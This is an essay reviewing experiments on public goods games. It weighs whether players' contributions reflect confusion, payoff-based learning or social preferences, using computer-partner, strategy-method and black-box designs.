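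Andreoni's evidence for informed giving in the last round is more direct. After the game, he asked the players which choice would earn the most in two hypothetical situations, and only two of the 40 in the regular game got this wrong. Those two were among the 22 who had given something in round ten. The other 20, half of the group, gave in the last round and could identify the choice that paid best, although the questions themselves may have made this clear to some of them.

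He also proposed that kindness explains part of the decline. By his count, confusion accounted for 81% of cooperative choices in round one and 14% in round ten, with most of the fall in the first five rounds. The number of givers hardly dropped over those rounds, so he inferred that many players who had come to understand the game tried cooperating deliberately before giving up.

### Programs in place of people

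Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, objected that Andreoni's rank-paid game could not be compared directly with the regular one. They kept the ordinary payoffs and replaced some students' partners with computer programs. Twenty students at the University of Arizona played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 50 tokens a round and m = 0.5. Another 32 each played with three programs.

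Houser and Kurzban matched the programs' contributions to those of the human groups. In round one, the human groups contributed 124 tokens on average, so the three programs contributed three-quarters of that, or 93. Before each choice, the experimenters told the player what the programs would contribute that round and reminded her that she could not affect it. Otherwise she might have contributed in the hope that the programs would respond.

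Players contributed 52.8% of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6% when playing with programs. Houser and Kurzban divided the second figure by the first and attributed 54% of all contributions to confusion. They noted that this estimate could be too high, because players might give to programs to save the experimenter money, to avoid looking greedy, or because they didn't believe the instructions. It could also be too low, because players might find the game easier to understand with programs, since they knew in advance what the programs would do.

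How easily players understand the game matters most for Houser and Kurzban's conclusion that reduced confusion could explain the entire decline in contributions. Contributions fell from 46% to 14% of the endowment with programs and from 62% to 51% with people. But if confusion fell by 32 percentage points in both conditions, social giving must have risen from 16% to 37%, which neither of the usual explanations predicts. It seems more likely that players with human partners stayed confused for longer, because their partners' unpredictable contributions hid how much they lost by contributing. In that case, some of the 37% is also confusion.

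These figures are also imprecise because there were only five human groups. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments: Comment*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) studied the decline by withholding the information players needed to understand the game. They estimated that at least 41% of it was due to learning while confused.

Because the groups stayed together, a selfish player who understood the game could also have given to people to keep them contributing. She would have no such reason to give with programs, so the subtraction wrongly attributes this giving to a social motive. She would also have no such reason in the final round, so the gap of 37 points in that round can't come from strategic giving by players who understood when the game would end.

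### The strategy method

What a player gives in an ordinary round depends partly on what she expects from the others. Fischbacher and Gächter removed the influence of these expectations with the *strategy method*. Each player fills in a 21-row table in advance with how much she would give at each average contribution by her partners. She also states one unconditional contribution. The experimenter then selects one player at random from each group, so any answer may determine what a player actually contributes. The other three make their unconditional contributions, and the selected player contributes whatever she wrote in the row for their average.

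Researchers usually interpret entries that rise with the others' average as a sign of concern for fairness, because a player's expectations can no longer affect her entries.

But confusion can affect them. Suppose a player thinks contributing pays only if enough others contribute, as in a joint project that needs a minimum number of backers. She will write low numbers in the top rows and high numbers in the bottom rows purely to make money. A player who has no idea what to do may also pick up this pattern from the table, because the only thing that changes from row to row is how much the others give.

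Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West tested this by having 72 people fill in the table for computer partners. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) reports that the participants fell into the same types as people do with human partners. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about 50% were conditional cooperators, both in this experiment and in an earlier one by the economists Ferraro and Vossler, and conditional cooperators misunderstood the game more often than free riders did. All of the participants had answered control questions. In the University of Oxford's release on the study, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), one of the researchers questioned whether people divide into fundamentally different social types, and thought it more useful to study when people cooperate than who does.

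The two experiments were small, and both compared their participants with people in other studies. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, therefore asked 845 people in Lausanne to fill in the table twice, once for playing with three people and once for playing with three computer programs. They told participants that the programs would contribute at random, and had each participant click a button to confirm that they were grouped only with the computer.

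| | With people | With programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Exact matchers | 10% | 8% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Most participants responded conditionally to programs whether they filled in that table before, after or at the same time as the one for people. For 64 participants, the experimenters filled in every row with zero beforehand. These participants could keep all their money by leaving the zeros unchanged, but 70% of them changed at least some of the entries for programs and so paid to contribute to them.

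Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin then compared each person's two tables. A person who cares about fairness and understands the game should match what other people give and give nothing to programs. Only 7% did so, while 65% were conditional cooperators with both people and programs.

The 7% is not an estimate of how many people care about others, because it counts only participants who wrote zero in all 21 rows for programs. A single careless entry was enough to exclude someone who gave generously to people. Many of the 65% may also have prosocial preferences that made little difference to their entries because they already thought contributing would earn them money. For the 65%, the results show only that their conditional cooperation with people can't be taken as evidence of a concern for fairness.

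The three experiments give very different figures for the share of contributions that remains without a social motive, but the figures follow a pattern.

| Experiment | Comparison with the game among people | First or only decision | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | Payment by rank | 58% | 20% |
| Houser and Kurzban | Programs as partners | 74% | 27% |
| Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin | Programs as partners | 89% | – |

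Inexperienced players give almost as much when nobody benefits as when other people do, but experienced players give far less when nobody benefits. An observer who has seen only someone's first few choices therefore has little evidence about that person's values. Giving that continues after many rounds is better evidence, although people may take longer to understand the game when they play with other people.

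### Social habits towards programs

A player might understand the payoffs and still treat a program as she would treat a person. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which participants cooperated about as often with a computer as with a human. When a roulette wheel chose the opposing move, they defected 16% more than they did with a human. If knowing that nobody else would benefit were enough to make people cooperate less, they should have defected as often with the computer as with the roulette wheel.

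However, the experimenters had told participants nothing about how the computer worked, so a participant could reasonably have suspected that it would learn from her moves and respond. In the public goods experiments, participants knew that the programs' contributions were fixed or random, so those programs were more like the roulette wheel. The Lausanne instructions may still have encouraged a social interpretation, since they described each program as a "virtual player" that would "make its own decision at random".

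Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin cite a study by Nielsen and colleagues in which participants who said they had treated computers as if they were humans also gave more to them. A habit of cooperating could explain this, but a confused participant who thought her best choice depended on her partners' contributions could also say she had treated the computers as humans. They add that if people cooperate with programs out of misplaced habit, they may do the same in a single anonymous game with strangers, so their choices there would still be a poor guide to what they prefer. They reply similarly to the suggestion that participants didn't believe the instructions, since people who distrust a laboratory could equally suspect that their supposed human partners are programs.

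This reply is correct about the usual experiments, but habit and confusion still differ. A person who matches others out of habit will keep doing so after someone explains the payoffs, while a confused person should stop. Neither habit nor confusion shows that a person cares about another's gain, but an observer has to know which one explains her behaviour to predict what she will do next.

### Explaining the payoffs to players

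If confusion causes people to contribute, they should contribute less once someone tells them which choice earns them the most. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested this with 93 students in Munich, who played in groups of three with 20 points each and m = 0.5. The experimenters gave everyone the standard instructions and told 45 of them, in an added paragraph, that contributing nothing maximises a player's own income whatever the others do, and that the group earns most if everybody contributes everything. They also warned these 45 that a player who contributes more than her partners earns less than they do.

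The share of conditional cooperators in the strategy method was 67% with the extra paragraph and 60% without it. Unconditional contributions averaged 8.0 with the paragraph and 9.2 without it, and contributions over ten further rounds averaged 7.5 and 9.1, respectively. None of these differences was significant, and Granulo and colleagues concluded that confusion about the best strategy is unlikely to explain cooperation.

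The experiment was too small to show that the explanation had no effect. Granulo and colleagues calculated that it could reliably detect only a fall of 3.8 points or more in unconditional contributions. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a rise of about 1.5 points to a fall of about 3.9, or 42% of what the uninformed players gave. The informed players also did no better on the control questions, so the explanation may not have improved their understanding much.

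The level of giving is more persuasive than the comparison. Players who had just read that they would earn most by contributing nothing still gave 8 of their 20 points. It is hard to attribute all of this to a misunderstanding of the payoffs. The players might have wanted to help, or followed what they took to be the experimenter's suggestion, since the paragraph they read also described full contributions as best for the group. A group of informed players with computer partners would have helped separate these explanations.

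Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, combined extra training with computer partners. In two experiments, participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before they could begin. They gave significantly more to people than to programs, and the distribution of types differed significantly between the two. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences are crucial when people play with each other, and suggested that participants who gave to programs may have been following a social norm.

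That suggestion complicates their own conclusion. If a norm leads participants to contribute when nobody benefits, it probably also accounts for part of what they give to people. Only the extra amount they give to people is evidence that they value another's gain, and even this could come from a norm they apply more strictly among people.

### Two questions about understanding

Much of the dispute that followed was about how to tell whether participants understand the game. Wang and colleagues asked participants how much they should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others had contributed 30 units in total. Only 2.5% answered incorrectly in one experiment and 4% in the other. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of participants in the second experiment failed the question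 that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used in 2016. The correct answer to that question was that the contribution that earns a player the most in a round does not depend on what the others contribute.

Strømland and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the game should answer both questions correctly. A participant might know that she should give nothing once the others have contributed 30, but think that her contribution can influence theirs within the same round. Only the question from 2016 can reveal this mistake, since the other one asks about a fixed total of 30.

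Wang and colleagues did not consider the 2016 question directly relevant to whether participants misunderstood the game. Their position is stronger for the strategy method than for ordinary rounds. A total of 30 from three partners is an average of 10, so their question is about one row of the table. A participant who answers zero and then writes 8 in that row knows she is giving up money. The 2016 question is also more abstract, and some participants may have answered yes because their earnings depend on the others, even though their best choice doesn't. Still, this probably doesn't account for all of the 74%.

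Participants who failed the 2016 question did not necessarily give more. Wang and colleagues found no significant relation between participants' answers and their types, but Strømland and colleagues note that a sample of 72 gave them very little chance of finding one. Strømland and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Fosgaard and colleagues, in which about 40% of 2,042 participants got a similar question wrong even after passing a quiz, and confusion affected which types participants were classified as.

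Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, criticised the design used by Wang and colleagues, who credited their ten control questions with reducing confusion but had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback. Participants also gave substantial amounts to programs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost nobody was confused.

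Fosgaard and Wengström recommend a longer, six-item test that pays for correct answers and covers both what is best for the player and what is best for the group. A participant who wrongly thinks that contributing earns them more will look kinder than they are, and one who doesn't realise that the group gains may look more selfish than they are. Fosgaard and Wengström also report that measured confusion changes substantially when the experimenter describes the game as taking from a common pot instead of giving to it. Similarly, Ferraro and Vossler's participants gave less to programs when the instructions called contributions donations instead of investments. An estimate of confusion from one set of instructions therefore may not hold for another.

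Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, maintained that researchers should not use confusion to explain cooperation in these experiments. The critics' demand for a comparison group seems justified to me on design grounds, since nobody can tell what training achieves without an untrained group.

Asking people whether they understood the task is a weaker test than either question. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants reported not fully understanding the task, and excluding them did not change the results. But participants who wrongly think that contributing earns them more money have no reason to report a problem.

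A better experiment would assign training at random and have both trained and untrained participants play with people and with programs. Granulo and colleagues propose a similar experiment, and expect that a clearer explanation of the best strategy against programs would bring contributions closer to zero.

### Cooperation that follows the group's gain

In Fallucchi and colleagues' experiment, most strong conditional cooperators matched their partners only when this benefited the group. To follow that rule, they had to know which choice was best for themselves, even in the games where it changed with the others' average choice. Their behaviour is therefore evidence that they understood the games, obtained without a quiz.

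The kind of confusion that Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin describe does not easily explain this. But in Lausanne, exact matching in the standard game was nearly as common with programs as with people, so matching in that game is not enough to identify an informed cooperator. Fallucchi and colleagues identify informed cooperators by how they change their rule between games, which can't be observed in the standard game alone.

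Nobody in their experiment played with programs, so it doesn't show whether these players care about their partners' earnings or about following a cooperative rule. An experimenter could find out by repeating the game in which 7 is always the most profitable contribution, this time with programs as partners. Both kinds of player would give 12 when playing with people who average 12. If programs that average 12 replaced those people, a player who cares about others' earnings would give 7, while a player who follows the rule regardless of who benefits would still give 12.

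### Camerer's objection

The behavioural economist Colin Camerer, among others, objected in 2013 that a modified public goods game is no longer the game it is meant to explain. Changing the partners or the way people make decisions may change their behaviour in unknown ways. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, for example, players with computer partners knew what the programs would contribute before choosing, while players with human partners did not have this information, so the two conditions differed in more than who benefited.

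The objection is a good reason not to treat the 54% or the 89% as a precise measure of confusion. It is weaker against the finding that most people pay to contribute when they have been told that nobody benefits. Anyone who attributes those contributions to some special feature of playing with programs still has to identify that feature and explain why it produces almost the same pattern as kindness towards people.

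One response is to change only what participants believe about their opponents. In 2025, *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* described an experiment that randomly assigned participants to instructions that called their opponents either "Bots" or "Players". The opponents can behave the same way in such conditions, but the experimenter must conceal what they are, and some laboratories, including the one in Lausanne, forbid deception.

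An honest alternative is to replace the human partners with programs one at a time. With k human partners and 3 − k programs, giving a unit in the keep-or-give game is worth −0.6 + 0.4ka to the player. At β = 3.38, an informed altruist with a = 0.4 would give 12% of the time with no human partners, 18% with one, 28% with two and 40% with three. The selfish player who overestimates her return would give 40% of the time however many partners were human. If giving hardly changed between zero and two human partners but jumped with three, the observer would suspect that having any program in the group altered the game in some other way.

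### Reading the results

The following readings apply to a single decision or to the last round of a game, where a selfish player can't profit from encouraging the others.

| Gives to people | Gives to programs | Most likely reading | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | She understands the payoffs and has a social motive | She finds the game harder to understand with people, or follows a norm that applies only to people |
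| Yes | Yes, but less | Social motives and confusion both contribute | A habit of cooperating that weakens with programs |
| Yes | Yes, equally | Her giving is not evidence of a social motive | A habit or norm, disbelief, or a mistake so large that kindness makes no difference |
| No | No | She understands the payoffs and puts little weight on others' gains | An altruism weight below the threshold, which is 0.5 at m = 0.4 |
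| Less than to programs | Yes | Confusion together with spite or a wish to beat other people | Chance, or a clearer explanation of the game with people |

When a player gives equally to people and programs, the observer can learn more by explaining the payoffs to her and running both games again. If she stops giving to programs but keeps giving to people, she has a social motive that her confusion had hidden. If she stops giving to both, her earlier contributions probably came from confusion, although she may still have an altruism weight too small to make giving worthwhile. If she keeps giving equally to both, a habit or norm becomes a more likely explanation, provided she can say which choice would earn her the most and believes the programs are not people.

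## Testing for learning by changing the feedback

An experimenter can study why contributions fall as people keep playing by changing what players see after each round. A single decision to contribute to computer programs, which benefits nobody, doesn't explain this decline. A payoff-based learner needs to see what she earned, while a conditional cooperator needs to know what the others gave. If contributions fall quickly when players see only their own earnings, and slowly when they see only their partners' contributions, learning is the better explanation.

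A player who knows the rules can calculate one kind of feedback from the other, so it is hard to hide only one of them. Suppose she plays in a group of four with 20 units and m = 0.4, contributes 8 and sees that she earned 27.2. She kept 12, so 15.2 came from the pot, which must have held 15.2 / 0.4 = 38 units. The others contributed 30 of those. She can now respond to their generosity even though nobody showed her their contributions. To rule this out, the experimenter has to hide the rules as well.

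### The black box

Burton-Chellew and West introduced a treatment of this kind in 2013 and describe it in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022).

1. In each round, the experimenters give the player some virtual coins and ask how many she wants to put into a virtual "black box".
2. They tell her that the box turns her input into an output by a mathematical function with a fixed part and a chance part, and that the function will stay the same.
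3. The computer groups her with other players without telling her, adds up their inputs and pays everyone by the ordinary public goods formula. What she takes for chance is the others' contributions.
4. She sees her input, her output and her earnings for the round, and then chooses again.

The player doesn't know that anyone else gains from her input, so kindness, fairness and spite can't affect her choices. She can improve her earnings only by trial and error. In a later experiment with the method, Burton-Chellew and West asked 216 players what they thought it was about. At most five mentioned anything social, and 57% wrote that it was about risk, gambling or investing.

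In the 2013 experiment, contributions declined in nearly the same way in the black box as in the ordinary game, where players knew the rules and saw what their partners gave. In both, contributions started at about 40 to 50% and fell to about 15% by the final round, when most players gave nothing and about 4% still gave everything. Burton-Chellew and West accept that this similarity doesn't prove that players in the ordinary game were learning from their earnings, but they argue that rejecting self-interest as an explanation requires assuming that those players understood the game perfectly and that the match was a coincidence.

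I think this overstates what the match shows, because even partial understanding would change the comparison. Suppose contributions start at 45% in both treatments, and a quarter of the players in the ordinary game understand the payoffs. If that quarter were selfish, they would give nothing and the average would fall to about 34%. Something in the ordinary game must then account for the other 11 points, and a social motive is an obvious candidate. Equal averages therefore suggest an absence of social motives only if the players learned almost nothing from the instructions.

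The black box shows that trial and error alone can produce the usual decline. To find out whether trial and error produced the decline in the ordinary game, an observer has to look at how individuals change their choices.

*Learning in a Black Box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2013) did this with the data from the same experiment. The 236 participants could contribute up to 40 coins in each of 20 rounds, in groups of four that the computer reshuffled every round. They played with m = 0.4 and with m = 1.6, where giving everything pays best. The table shows what players in the black box did next, depending on what had just happened to their earnings. The sizes of the changes in contributions exclude players who repeated their previous contribution.

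| Next choice | Earnings rose or stayed the same | Earnings fell |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the same contribution | 33% | 23% |
| Average size of a change, in coins | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Average change after raising her contribution | −1.6 | −6.5 |
| Average change after lowering her contribution | +2.5 | +5.5 |

Players kept the same contribution more often after a success and made larger changes after a failure. They didn't follow the directional rule exactly, since they tended to reverse direction even after a successful change. A player who has just raised her contribution is more likely to be near the top of the range, where she has more room to go down than up. But the tendency to reverse was weaker after a success, whether the player had raised or lowered her contribution, as learning predicts.

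The last row of the table helps separate learners from conditional cooperators, because only a learner treats higher earnings after giving less as a reason to keep giving less. Nax and colleagues found the learner's pattern in every treatment, including those where players saw what the others gave. The published version, *Learning in a black box* (2016), again reports these habits among players with full information about the game. Some players were therefore probably learning from their earnings even when they could have responded to their partners. The constant reshuffling of groups may have contributed, because players have less reason to match last round's partners when their next partners will be different.

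### Influence over one's own earnings

A learner should find some public goods games much harder than others. Burton-Chellew and West measure the difficulty by the share of the possible variation in a player's earnings that she controls herself. Let everyone have an endowment of 1. By moving from one end of her range to the other, a player changes her own earnings by |1 − m|. The N − 1 others can change them by up to m each, or m(N − 1) in total. Her influence is therefore

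$$i = \frac{|1-m|}{|1-m| + m(N-1)}$$

With N = 3 and m = 0.4, this is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8) = 0.43. Raising the group size to 12 lowers it to 0.6/(0.6 + 4.4) = 0.12, because eleven other people now affect her earnings. Keeping three players but raising m to 0.8 gives 0.2/(0.2 + 1.6) = 0.11, because a mistake now reduces her earnings less and her partners' choices affect them more.

Influence measures the extremes, but a learner is more concerned with how closely her earnings follow her own choices in a typical series of rounds. If everyone picks contributions at random from the same range, the correlation between a player's contributions and her earnings is, in the long run,

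$$-\frac{1-m}{\sqrt{(1-m)^2 + m^2(N-1)}}$$

for m below 1. A value of −1 would mean that she always earned less when she gave more, and 0 would mean that her earnings contained no sign of what giving costs. The table adds the chance that a player who gives 5 coins more than in the previous round, out of 20, will see her earnings rise if the others choose at random.

| Game | Influence | Correlation | Chance that giving 5 more seems to pay |
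|---|---|---|---|
| N = 3, m = 0.4 | 0.43 | −0.73 | 27% |
| N = 12, m = 0.4 | 0.12 | −0.41 | 40% |
| N = 3, m = 0.8 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 45% |

Burton-Chellew and West tested these three games as black boxes with the 216 participants. Everyone played all three games for 16 rounds each, but the analysis used only the first game each person played, to exclude experience from earlier games. In the game where influence was highest, contributions fell from 46% to 15%. In the other two, they finished at just over 50%, with no sign of learning on average.

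This result matters for interpreting ordinary games because it shows that high contributions lasting 16 rounds can come from people who don't know they are helping anyone. A group with a high m or many members may also keep giving, and so look more public-spirited than a small group with a low m, only because it has had less chance to learn.

The players' learning is a complication because it changes what their partners see. As the others in a small group approach contributing nothing, their contributions vary less, and a player can more easily notice the cost of their own. In their 2022 paper on the method, Burton-Chellew and West removed this effect by replacing the hidden people with hidden programs that always contributed at random. They tested 222 new participants and found no significant difference in the rate of decline in any of the three games. In the easiest game, players gave 3.0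 of their 20 coins in the last round with hidden people and 4.7 with hidden programs. This difference was not significant, but it is in the direction expected if people who learn make learning easier for each other.

They also had people play the two difficult games with programs for 40 rounds instead of 16. Final contributions were 5.4 coins in the large group and 6.2 in the small group with m = 0.8, compared with 9.7 and 9.4 after 16 rounds. The players had been learning, but too slowly for it to be clear in the short games. Those who thought there was a best number of coins to contribute put it at 4.0 and 3.5 on average after the long games, and at 8.0 and 8.9 after the short ones. After 40 rounds, people with no social motive still contributed more than a quarter of their coins, so an observer can't assume that any giving left at the end of a game is kindness.

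### Rates of decline in 237 games

The learning hypothesis predicts that contributions will fall faster in games where players have more influence. Burton-Chellew and West tested this on their collection of 237 ordinary games, which covered 47 combinations of group size (2 to 100) and m (0.02 to 0.8). Contributions did fall faster where influence was higher. Influence predicted the rate of decline better than group size and m entered separately, and the average correlation in simulations of random play predicted it better still.

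They compared these models with several prosocial ones. If players dislike absolute differences in contributions or earnings, neither N nor m should affect how fast contributions decline. If players care about differences relative to average earnings, a larger multiplier mN should slow the decline, because the same gap is a smaller share of higher earnings. In other models, cooperators are more patient when contributing does more good, measured by the multiplier, the number of people who benefit, the benefit to each person or the total benefit to others.

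None of these scored close to the learning models on a combined measure of fit and complexity. Burton-Chellew and West then searched all 14 combinations of group size, m and round for the best-fitting model, whether or not any theory supported it. The best one let both group size and m alter the rate of decline, as learning predicts, but it still fitted less well than influence did.

But there is another prosocial model that would be much harder to distinguish from learning. The altruism weight above which giving is worthwhile is a* = (1 − m)/(m(N − 1)), the cost of a unit over its benefit to others, and influence is simply

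$$i = \frac{a^*}{1+a^*}$$

Altruism is therefore cheapest in exactly the games where players have the least influence. Altruists who lose patience sooner when giving costs more relative to its benefit would produce the same ranking of games as learners. The prosocial models included the total benefit to others, but not this ratio of cost to benefit.

Other results still favour learning. The simulated correlations fitted better than influence, and they rank games differently. For example, the two difficult black boxes have almost the same a*, at 0.14 and 0.13, but correlations of −0.41 and −0.17. Among the 27 games that showed each player what everyone else had given and earned, influence no longer significantly predicted the decline. A learner can see in such games that people who give less earn more, so she doesn't need a clear signal from her own earnings, whereas displaying this information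 doesn't change the cost of altruism. If many players were weighing cost against benefit, one would also expect contributions to rise when m doubled, but *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* did not find clearly higher contributions.

Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that the analysis uses average contributions in each round, so it can't show who changed or why. An average can fall because everyone gives a little less or because a few people stop giving. Burton-Chellew and West respond that earlier experiments support learning at the level of individuals too.

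The comparison also tested each explanation only on its own, so it could miss a mixture of the two. Suppose disappointed kindness lowers contributions by one point a round in every game, and learning lowers them by a further zero to three points, depending on influence. Influence would then predict the differences between games very well, and a model with disappointment alone would fail, even though disappointment was lowering contributions in every game. Comparing ordinary games with the black boxes could help detect this effect. Where influence was about 0.12, contributions to the box did not fall in 16 rounds, so a clear fall over 16 rounds in ordinary games with the same influence would need some explanation besides learning from one's own earnings.

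### Four kinds of feedback

Burton-Chellew and Guérin kept the ordinary game and told players the rules, but varied what players saw after each round. They put 616 participants in Lausanne into 154 groups of four, with 20 units each and m = 0.4. Participants first played one round with programs that contributed at random, then nine rounds with the same three people, then one more round with programs. Finally, they answered two questions, one about the payoffs and one about their motives.

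The rates of decline below are in percentage points per round. The last column is the share of groups in which contributions fell significantly over the nine rounds.

| Feedback after each round | Groups | Rate of decline | Groups with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about 1.0 | 24% |
| Partners' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 | 65% |

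Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among players who saw only their earnings and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only their partners' contributions. But players who know the rules can use their earnings to work out what their partners gave, as the opening example showed. So some of the fast decline in the earnings condition could have come from conditional cooperators responding to what they worked out about their partners.

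A cleaner comparison is between players who saw only contributions and players who saw both contributions and their own earnings. Suppose a player gives 8 and sees that her partners gave 10 on average. If she understands the rules, she can calculate that she earned 12 + 0.4 × 38 = 27.2, so displaying that number tells her nothing new. If everyone understood the game and cared only about what others contributed, contributions should have declined equally in the two conditions. But adding the redundant number made contributions fall 1.5 points a round faster (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.5). At least some players must have used their earnings to learn something the instructions had not made clear to them, or responded to the display for another reason.

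Burton-Chellew and Guérin describe the effect of social information as small or negligible, but their estimates are less precise than that suggests. Seeing partners' contributions made the decline 0.9 points a round faster than seeing nothing, with a confidence interval from 2.2 points faster to 0.5 points slower. A difference of 2.2 points is almost as large as the average decline in the 237 games. The evidence for a small effect is stronger when players also saw their earnings. Adding partners' contributions then made the decline 0.2 points slower, and the interval excludes a decline more than about one point faster.

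These comparisons don't give a single figure for how much of the decline is due to learning. Earnings feedback adds about 2.6 points a round if players would otherwise see nothing, but 1.5 if they already see contributions. In both comparisons, it has a larger effect than social feedback.

Players might also have kept contributing to set an example when their partners could see what they gave. Burton-Chellew and Guérin therefore showed players each partner's contribution in one year's sessions and only the group average in the next year's. Earnings feedback drove the decline in contributions in both years.

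The rounds with programs add evidence that players were learning about the game itself. Contributions to programs averaged 41% before the nine rounds and between 27% and 35% afterwards, depending on the feedback, and they fell most among players who had seen their earnings. Disappointment with human partners would be no reason to give less to a program. Even players who got no feedback cut their contributions to programs by 9 points, perhaps because they had time to think and to reread the instructions. So payoff-based learning is not the only way people come to understand the game.

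Players who had seen only their earnings didn't fully apply what they had learned when they switched from playing with people to playing with programs. They gave 18% in their last round with people and at least 27% in the next round, with programs. One explanation is that many still thought the best contribution depended on what others gave. Their human partners had almost stopped giving, while the programs gave half on average. This increase also weakens the argument from Andreoni's restart, because contributions can recover after a change of partners even when the new partners can't benefit.

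Answers to the final questions support the idea that players were confused about this. Only 25% correctly answered no to the 2016 question about whether the best contribution depends on what others give, while 53% answered yes, 19% "sometimes" and 3% didn't know. Before the nine rounds, 86% of those who did not answer correctly had given something to programs, compared with 69% of those who did. After the rounds, the figures were 77% and 49%. The question therefore picks up some of the confusion, but nearly half of those who answered correctly still gave money away after the rounds, when nobody could benefit.

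The survey asked 568 people which of four descriptions best fitted their motives with human partners. Of these, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves, 6% making more than others, 28% avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12% helping the group at their own expense. Burton-Chellew and Guérin treat the share of selfish answers as a minimum, because people tend to present themselves as kinder than they are. That is reasonable, but the question came after the game, so some people may have been describing what they had ended up doing. And if the answers are taken at face value, two in five players had a social motive, a sizeable minority for an observer's model to leave out.

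### Prosocial players can learn from payoffs too

Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that most players are self-interested and confused. The effect of earnings feedback is good evidence that players are confused but weaker evidence that they are self-interested, because an altruist can also be wrong about what giving costs.

Suppose a player in a group of four has an altruism weight of 0.3 and wrongly thinks that m is 0.6. She believes that giving a unit costs her 0.4 and brings the others 1.8, which is worth 0.54 to her, so she gives. After several rounds, she realises that m is really 0.4. She now sees that giving a unit costs her 0.6 and that the others' gain is worth only 0.36 to her, so she stops. If the experimenter had hidden her earnings, she might have gone on giving. A selfish learner's contributions would respond to the feedback in the same way and also end at zero.

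Once both players have learned, the experimenter can tell the altruist from the selfish player by actually raising m to 0.6. If both understand the change, the altruist will start giving again and the selfish player won't. The experimenter can therefore identify how a player learns by changing the feedback, then change the payoffs to help identify what she wants.

Displaying earnings may also make a player think more about money. She could know what giving costs and still give less when every round ends with a figure for her own income. Huck and colleagues' results suggest that payoff information can have such an effect outside public goods games too. The later rounds with programs can't rule out this effect, because a player who thinks more about her income will also give less to a program.

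An experimenter could test this more directly by adding a random bonus to the earnings on the screen without showing its size. Players would be told that the bonus doesn't depend on anyone's contribution, and they would see their partners' contributions separately. A conditional cooperator who understands the game would respond to the contributions and ignore the bonus. A payoff-based learner would tend to repeat her last contribution after a large bonus. If the display only made people think more about money, contributions would fall, but the size of the bonus would make no difference.

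### Beliefs and imperfect matching

Fischbacher and Gächter explain the decline without any learning about payoffs. Before each of ten rounds, they asked players to guess the average contribution of their partners, and paid them a little extra for guessing well. The computer formed new groups every round, so players had little reason to give in the hope of a return. The same people filled in the strategy-method table, either before or after the ten rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter could therefore compare what each player gave in a round with what her table implied for her guess in that round.

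Guesses and contributions fell together in all six sessions, and contributions were nearly always lower than guesses. Players formed each new guess by averaging their last guess with what they had just seen. Their contributions were strongly related to what their tables predicted, and depended on their guesses even more than the tables implied.

A simplified example shows how this process leads to a decline. Suppose each player expects the others to give 10, contributes 80% of what she expects, and then moves her expectation halfway towards what she observes. Everyone gives 8 in round one, so in round two expectations drop to 9 and contributions to 7.2. Both keep falling by a tenth each round, and contributions are about 3.1 by round ten. Contributions would stay at 10 if players fully matched their expectations, and at 8 if they never revised them. Contributions keep falling because expectations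 fall, but expectations fall only because players give less than they expect from others. Fischbacher and Gächter therefore attribute the decline to imperfect matching rather than changing beliefs.

This explanation fits their data well, but it doesn't predict that redundant information about earnings will speed up the decline. In Lausanne, it could explain part of the fall among players who saw only their partners' contributions. It could also explain part of the fall among players who saw nothing, if they expected others to give less as the game went on.

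The explanation also assumes that a player's table stays the same while her expectations change. Luciano Andreozzi, Matteo Ploner and Ali Seyhun Saral tested this in *The stability of conditional cooperation* by asking for a new table in every round. In their experiment, 134 people in Trento played ten rounds of a two-player game with changing partners. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer 0, 50 or 100 to the other, who received three times as much. One player moved first and the other could respond. Before learning their roles, the players all stated what they would do as first mover and how they would respond to each possible transfer.

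In round one, 67% of players chose to return more when they received more, and about 22% chose to return nothing whatever they received. Only 26% of players kept the same responses throughout. Of those who started as exact matchers, 30% were still matching most often in the last five rounds, while 77% of those who started by returning nothing stayed with that response. Many matchers switched to returning nothing, and almost nobody switched the other way.

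Expectations explained some of this, since players who expected more from others were more likely to choose a conditional response. But the odds of choosing one still fell by about 16% a round after allowing for expectations. Fischbacher and Gächter had found similar tables before and after ten rounds of play, but each of their players filled in the table only once, so nobody saw the results of one table before filling in another.

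Andreozzi and colleagues consider several reasons for the change. Selfish players may have learned that returning a transfer doesn't pay when partners keep changing. Reciprocators may have stopped rewarding generosity after finding that others wouldn't reward theirs. To test the second idea, the experimenters showed some first movers their partner's full set of responses. This made no significant difference, so Andreozzi and colleagues thought learning about the game played the larger part. Players might also have cooperated strategically because they had some chance of meeting the same people again, then stopped as the end approached.

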